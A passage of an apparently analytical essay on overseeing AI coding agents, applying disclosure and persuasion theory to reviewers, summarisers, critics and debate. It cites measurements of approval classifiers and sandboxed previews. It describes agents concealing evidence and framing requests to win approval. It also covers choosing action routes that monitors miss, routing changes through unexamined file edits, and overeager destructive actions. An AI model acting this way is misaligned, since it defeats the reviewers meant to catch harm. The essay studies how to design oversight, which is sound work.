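If concealing evidence reduces the agent's reward, the effect reverses. Suppose the reward equals the reviewer's probability that the action is safe, silence leaves her at 0.6, and hiding evidence lowers the reward by 0.1. An agent whose evidence supports only 0.5 is then indifferent about disclosing it. If a summariser will reveal the truth half the time, the reviewer's probability after silence averages 0.55, so the agent expects a reward of 0.45 and discloses instead. Kartik and colleagues prove that in this case the receiver (here, the reviewer) always gains from a second sender (the summariser). If neither disclosing nor concealing reduces the reward, the second sender doesn't change what the first discloses, and the receiver gets more information. A developer who adds a summariser should therefore also penalise omissions,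 by more than the effort of including the omitted facts.

These results hold only if each source has its own evidence. If two sources that both want approval may hold the same proof, each discloses more even without costs, because silence from both looks worse than silence from one. Two sources that each have the proof half the time are like one that has it three quarters of the time. In the earlier model of missing evidence, the reviewer would then start rejecting routine actions that come without proof, which would raise her average from 0.5 to 0.675.

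### Summarisers with interests of their own

Whoever supplies the summariser may have goals other than keeping the reviewer well informed. Economists have studied this problem with certifiers, such as rating agencies that assess a seller's product. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the value of the trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

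An example in *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows why sellers would pay for a certificate that contains so little information. Each seller knows the chance that its product is good, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who puts the chance at *θ* is willing to pay *θ*². The certifier sells a blank certificate for 1/4. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, so practically every seller buys the certificate. Buyers then put the chance at its average of 1/2 and pay (1/2)² = 1/4, all of which goes to the certifier.

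The certifier can do better by selling the same blank certificate at a range of prices and letting everyone see which price each seller chose. More confident sellers choose higher prices, which reveals what they know, and average revenue rises to 1/3. The certifier runs no tests in this example, even though testing every product would raise the total value of trade to 1/2. Confident sellers are more likely to get good test results, so they would be tempted by any test priced for less confident sellers, and the certifier would have to leave them part of the gain. Celik and Strausz prove more generally that a monopoly certifier's most profitable scheme reveals everything sellers already know but restricts new evidence.

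The comparison is loose because agents don't pay for summaries one action at a time. It applies better to an outside firm that developers pay to assess their agents. Such a firm might faithfully report what the developer already knows but skimp on new tests, which a reviewer needs when the agent is honestly mistaken.

A summariser whose goal is to get actions approved could even help an untrustworthy agent. It could publish a rule that commits it to recommending only 7/12 of harmful unusual actions, a commitment the agent can't make. The approval rate would rise from 0 to 87.5%, but the reviewer's average payoff would still be 0.

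Anthropic and OpenAI each supply both the agent and its automatic reviewer. They lose customers' trust if an agent destroys a database, but they are also selling agents that can work without interruption. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which gives it a reason to keep the reviewer's refusals rare.

It also matters who orders the summary. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate is bad news if the seller decides whether to get one, but uninformative if the buyer does. Suppose summaries are perfectly reliable. If the reviewer orders one for a random half of routine actions, she averages 0.7. If the agent can easily order one and she rejects any action without one, only harmful actions arrive without one, and she averages 0.9.

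### A reviewer that never reads the agent's prose

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode makes a decision instead of writing a summary, but its designers still had to choose what information to give it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, which could contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Anthropic also removes the tool outputs, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

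Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs. This made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing. Since Anthropic added both at once, the comparison can't show how much harm the messages did by themselves. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

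The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Reviewer's payoff, routine action | Reviewer's payoff, unusual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The first two columns are Anthropic's measurements, and the payoffs apply them to the running example. The second stage is worth having for routine actions, but the filter does better alone for unusual ones. The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

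In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that permission was a weak point. On 128 requests that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

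OpenAI's automatic reviewer reads the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues rely on separating the reviewer's role from the main agent's, because the main agent is trained to finish tasks and so has a reason to treat an approval request as another obstacle. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions in a test with synthetic cases. Anthropic's figure was 83%, but on different cases, so we can't tell from comparing the two whether reading the agent's messages does harm. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could still write a request that looks benign.

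In both products, the reviewer comes from the same developer as the agent, so their errors may well be correlated.

### Reporting what the command did

Removing the agent's prose doesn't help if the record contains too little information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Software then writes a report, independently of the agent, listing the files changed, the attempted network connections and any reads of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace of system calls. A language model reads the report and decides whether to approve the command. If it rejects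 the command, the software restores the workspace.

To test it, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the deciding model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
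| Full dialogue with the agent | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could reduce harm only by also blocking many safe actions. A reviewer of routine actions would do better to ignore a system that blocks 61.8% of safe ones. Even if it caught every harmful action, she would average only 0.34 by following it, compared with 0.5 by approving everything.

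The model did better when it read only the command and its effects than when it also read the dialogue. This fits Anthropic's experience, but the difference is between one task and eight, and each system ran each task once. In these tasks nobody could have wanted the file destroyed, so the model didn't need the user's messages to recognise harm. In ordinary work, though, a user may well ask for a deletion.

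Giving the evidence to the agent was much less effective. A rival system, YoloFS, shows the agent what its command changed and leaves it to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the same 102 tasks ended in harm. The agent reversed something in 66 tasks, and 33 of the 36 tasks where it reversed nothing ended in harm. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Caper decides before the changes become permanent.

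Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that the text would reveal nothing, which favours their method. On a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, harm fell from 19.7% without any approval to 14.8% with Anthropic's auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it has to block network access. Tools may also behave differently in the copy than on the live system.

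### What an outside summary loses

A summariser that ignores the agent's account also loses whatever was true in it. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, Anthropic's classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a search from one it made up, because it never receives the tool output, which would show where the name came from. Anthropic openly accepts this loss.

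Software can restore some of the context without going through the agent. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts directly from the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

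The agent's private knowledge is harder to replace. An agent may have noticed that two databases have confusingly similar names, or may have given up on a check halfway through, and the log won't necessarily show why. One solution is for the reviewer to count the agent's warnings but ignore its reassurances. A warning is credible because it lowers the agent's chance of approval. If an otherwise self-serving agent warned the reviewer about a fifth of its harmful actions, and these were no easier or harder for the 80% summariser to spot than the rest, the reviewer's average on routine actions would rise from 0.775 to 0.79. This small gain lasts only while training doesn't punish the agent for speaking up. One way to protect the gain is to reward self-reports separately.

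Even when an agent's wording no longer affects the decision, its choice of action still can. Suppose there are two ways to carry out the same harmful step, and the summariser catches 80% of cases done the first way and 40% done the second. An agent trained to win approval will learn to use the second, and the reviewer's average on routine actions will fall from 0.775 to 0.615, just as it would if the summariser had copied the agent's framing. This can happen without any intent to evade review. Ji and colleagues found that agents made 36.8% of their changes through file edits that the classifier doesn't examine, often because the usual command wasn't available.

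The same pressure can also make the agent's actions safer. If the summariser judges actions by their effects, proposing a safer action may be the easiest way to win approval. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a command for updating a database would also have deleted three tables. After Caper refused it, the agent backed up the database and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

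## Opposed and competing accounts

Instead of a neutral summariser, the reviewer could hear from a second party with a stake in her decision. One example is a critic, an AI system that its developer rewards whenever she rejects a proposal. The critic is as biased as the agent, but in the opposite direction.

In the earlier example of ten checks, when the agent alone chose which three results to report, its summaries of unusual actions did not improve the reviewer's decisions. Suppose a critic with access to the same ten results also reports three, choosing failures whenever there are any. At least two checks fail for 95% of harmful actions but only 26% of safe ones. If the reviewer rejects unusual actions whenever the critic shows at least two failures, she averages 0.46, as much as if she had seen all ten results. For routine actions, she should reject only when the critic shows three failures,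 which raises her average from 0.505 to 0.77.

### When each side can prove its case

Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that it generally isn't enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the central result, which is that full revelation is the only equilibrium if senders can prove what they know and, in every state of the world, some sender wants that state known.

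A reviewer who draws no conclusions from silence still earns the full 0.7 and 0.9, without having to notice what a summary leaves out. She rejects harmful actions because the critic proves they are harmful, approves unusual safe actions because the agent proves they are safe, and approves safe routine actions by default.

With a critic, the reviewer also doesn't need a list of possible harms. Earlier, a reviewer who had never heard of eight of the twelve kinds of harm averaged −0.1 on unusual actions, because the agent had no reason to mention them. A critic has a reason to, and she averages 0.7 if it can prove whichever harm applies.

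Each premise can fail for a real agent and critic. Someone must have an incentive to reveal the harm, which won't be true if the developer also trains the critic on users' approvals. The critic must also be able to prove the harm. If it can do so 80% of the time, the reviewer averages 0.82 on routine actions. On unusual actions, the critic's silence should raise the reviewer's probability of safety from 0.7 to 0.92, but a reviewer who ignores silence will stay at 0.7. If the agent can't prove safety either, she will reject every unusual action and get 0, while a reviewer who took silence into account would average 0.46.

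Opposition between the agent and the critic doesn't help the reviewer if neither side's statements can be checked. The agent always wants approval and the critic always wants rejection, so they face the same contest whether the action is safe or harmful. In game theory such a contest has a single value, so the chance of approval must be the same in both cases. This puts the reviewer back at 0 and 0.5. A penalty for lying improves matters. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when senders are penalized for falsifying information, more informative reporting by one encourages it in the other.

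The critic must also expect to gain enough from searching to justify the effort. If a rejection is worth 1 to it, looking for harm in a routine action gains it only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average. If only 2% of actions were harmful, the average gain would be 0.016, and the critic would stop looking if the effort outweighed that gain.

### Rival senders in the laboratory

Agents that offer rival proposals also compete, but each may be able to disclose facts only about its own work. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested this kind of competition with 173 people in a game much like the earlier example with five quality levels. Each sender received a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. Receivers guessed the number, and senders earned more from higher guesses. In one version, a receiver faced two senders and chose a favourite, who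 then had a 75% chance of being the one paid for that round.

| Sender's number | Share revealed with one sender | Share revealed with two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition moved senders closer to full disclosure. Receivers earned more because numbers were hidden from them less often, in 35% of cases instead of 42%. Their guesses about the hidden numbers were not significantly better.

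This protection may not extend to selective framing. Sheth describes an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition increased disclosure, but buyers didn't account for how sellers selected evidence and ended up no better off. In theoretical work, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, find that even competing sellers can exploit buyers who misread silence when high quality is likely from the start. Reviewers are in the same position with routine actions.

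### Advocates and the burden of proof

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares employing two opposed advocates with employing one neutral investigator. It assumes that nobody can observe how hard they work and that pay can depend only on the final decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as showing that two opposed advocates are better than one unbiased agent, because they either produce more information or receive less surplus pay.

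Suppose one advocate can search for evidence in favour of an action and another for evidence against it. Each search takes effort *k* and succeeds half the time. The reviewer postpones the decision if both searches succeed or both fail, and otherwise follows the evidence. An advocate wins only if its own search succeeds and its rival's fails, which happens a quarter of the time, so a payment of 4*k* for winning is just enough to make it search.

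In this example, a neutral investigator who does both searches settles the decision half the time, but one search would settle it just as often. Paying the investigator for a settled decision therefore gives them no reason to do the second search, and paying for postponement gives them no reason to search at all. No combination of payments for the three possible decisions gets the investigator to do both searches.

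AI developers can also reward a neutral summariser for warnings that prove correct. The argument for advocates is therefore strongest where nobody later learns the truth, as when an exposed login token goes unnoticed.

Opposed parties also let the reviewer decide who has to prove what. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), the economist Hyun Song Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears both sides. In Shin's model, hearing both sides is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof in the way that reveals the most information.

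In a simple version of the approval game, each side may have proof of the truth and shows it only when doing so helps its case. The reviewer would find the truth 60% of the time by investigating on their own.

| Source of evidence | Decision if nobody offers proof | Payoff, routine action | Payoff, unusual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own investigation, 60% | Approve routine, reject unusual | 0.74 | 0.42 |
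| Agent 60%, critic 60% | Approve routine, reject unusual | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Agent 90%, critic 30% | Reject | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Agent 30%, critic 90% | Approve | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The gain comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side, whose silence then counts against it. Shin (1996) explained in a working paper of the same title that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, and the table shows the same pattern. An agent usually knows more about its own action than a critic does, so the agent should normally bear the burden. The critic then adds nothing in this version, because the reviewer rejects unproved actions anyway.

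Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model a court that compares the most favourable evidence from each party and a neutral investigator who averages a sample. They find that neither method is always better. Interested parties know more, but the extreme results they present can be a poor guide to typical ones.

### When another sender cannot reduce information

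Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information a receiver gets. Their senders choose which tests to run before knowing the results, and everyone sees the results. In one example, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each patient. Each drug works well with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from each firm, with firm 1 first.

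| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Firm 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

When two rival drug firms can each reveal only the quality of their own drug, each does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the firms colluded, both would reveal their own drug's quality. If each firm could also reveal the quality of its rival's drug, it would gain by doing so, and the problem would disappear. Two agents proposing rival patches could face the same problem if each could test only its own patch.

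Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add exactly the information needed to reach any more informative outcome the whole group could produce. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for competition never to produce less information than collusion, regardless of what the senders want. If colluding senders would reveal more, at least one must benefit from the extra information, and that sender could supply it alone. When senders also have access to the same tests, adding another sender can't make the least informative equilibria less informative.

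In the approval game, an agent and a critic that can both run any test would reveal everything. If their tests left the reviewer's probability of safety above 0 but below 0.8, she would reject, and the agent would gain by revealing the truth because the action might be safe. If they left it at 0.8 or above but short of certainty, she would approve, and the critic would gain by revealing the truth. Only certainty leaves neither side with a reason to reveal more. Her averages are then 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 0 and 0.5 when the agent alone chose the reporting rule.

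Senders acting separately can reveal less useful information than they would together, even though the theorem guarantees that it is never less informative. Some outcomes can't be ranked by informativeness because each contains something the other lacks. Suppose the reviewer needs to know which branches are merged. Two senders would both most like her to learn only that, would settle for her learning only the branches' ages, and want to avoid her learning both. Together they would reveal the merge status. Acting separately, they could get stuck revealing the ages, since neither would then want to add the merge status.

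The model also assumes that tests are free, that senders move at the same time, and that no sender can bury another's evidence under useless messages. A critic that attaches thirty trivial warnings to every proposal would violate the last assumption. When senders take turns, each may stay quiet for fear of provoking further disclosures it doesn't want.

### Misaligned agents whose interests balance

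A reviewer may have access to several AI systems without any of them being a pure opponent of the others. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults AIs that all have different aims from hers. Each developer commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, and the user, knowing these rules, consults the AIs and makes a decision. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the AIs' payoffs comes close to her own. Formally, there must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every decision *a* and state *y*

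|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

Here *U*ᵢ is an AI's payoff, *u* is the user's, and *ε* is the largest error. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults several medical AIs. Each AI's payoff rewards good treatment but also favours a different company's drugs. The biases cancel out if every relevant company has an AI that favours its drugs.

For a two-agent version of the approval game, suppose the critic loses 5 if a harmful action gets through and is otherwise indifferent.

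| Outcome | Agent | Critic | Sum, equal to the reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a safe action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approves a harmful action | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the agent nor the critic is enough alone. The agent's best rule for unusual actions gives the reviewer a payoff of 0, and rejecting everything would suit the critic. With both present, her getting 0 under the agent's rule can't be an equilibrium. The agent would average 0.875 and the critic −0.875, so the critic could raise its own payoff to 0 by revealing everything. The agent's and critic's payoffs add up to the reviewer's, so whenever full disclosure would help her, it would help at least one of them.

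Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result:

- If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to her best decision, she gets within 2*ε* of that payoff in every equilibrium among the misaligned AIs.
- If an aligned AI could only help her estimate the value of each option, she still does nearly as well, provided she reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the option that looks best. This requires, roughly, that her information and the AIs' overlap instead of being useful only in combination.
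- If she evaluates all the AIs and then relies on the best one, she gets within 2*ε* of what an aligned AI would give her, with no assumptions about who knows what.

These guarantees fail when every agent benefits from approval. Any weighted combination of such agents' payoffs is at least as high for approving a harmful action as for rejecting it, whereas the reviewer's payoff is 4 lower for approving it. This makes *ε* at least 2, so the guarantee for unusual actions is at best 0.7 − 4 = −3.3, which is useless. Adding a hundred more such agents wouldn't help, because they could all follow the rule that recommends 7/12 of harmful actions, and none would gain by revealing more.

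A critic that always wants rejection doesn't satisfy the condition either, because no mixture of "always approve" and "always reject" depends on whether the action is safe. Yet such a critic forced full disclosure in the previous example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also arise by accident, if developers all try to match the user's interests and make independent errors. By their formula, 254 AIs would be enough to reduce *ε* to 0.1 with 95% probability when there are two decisions, two states and payoffs between 0 and 1. But if training rewards approval, the AIs all err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error.

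Their experiments mostly test whether good combinations of AIs exist. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings, which stood in for misaligned AIs. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although a simple average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI. Combinations of nine models also matched individual Americans' poll answers better than any one model did. The results are encouraging for differences in taste and opinion, but they don't show whether agents share a bias toward approval.

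The researchers also computed equilibria for markets of up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and adding a second AI usually helped considerably. No language model chose what to disclose in these simulations.

The AIs also have to respond to one another. In the paper's courtroom example, a judge's payoff is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. The judge averages 2 under full disclosure. If each lawyer chooses what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, the judge averages 5/3, no more than without any information. Developers who train an agent and a critic separately could run into the same problem.

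### Does debate make omissions costly?

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in turns and a human judge picks the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Collina and colleagues write that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024 and 2025) later studied, in theory, which problems allow an honest debater to win with limited computing power and only a few human judgements.

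Debate makes omissions easier to find. In the branch example, the opponent only has to point to the colleague's unmerged branch, and the reviewer can check one log entry instead of reading the whole log. But an agent that has to argue for approval still gains by leaving the branch out, as it did when paired with a neutral summariser.

The agent has more reason to be candid if it can choose which side to argue and gets the same reward for winning on either. Suppose the opponent exposes 80% of harmful actions. If the agent argues for approving a harmful action, it wins 20% of the time, but if it argues for rejecting the action, it should nearly always win. The opponent must also be able to expose false warnings, or the agent could win by recommending that the reviewer reject everything.

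Collina and colleagues note that debaters want to win, whereas the AIs in their own model want to influence what the user does. An agent with a task to finish may want both. If it values approval at 1 and winning the debate at *W*, hiding a harm gives it 0.2 × (1 + *W*) on average and admitting it gives about *W*, so admitting it is the better choice when *W* is at least 0.25. A penalty of 0.25 for omissions would also keep an agent honest alongside a neutral summariser with the same detection rate.
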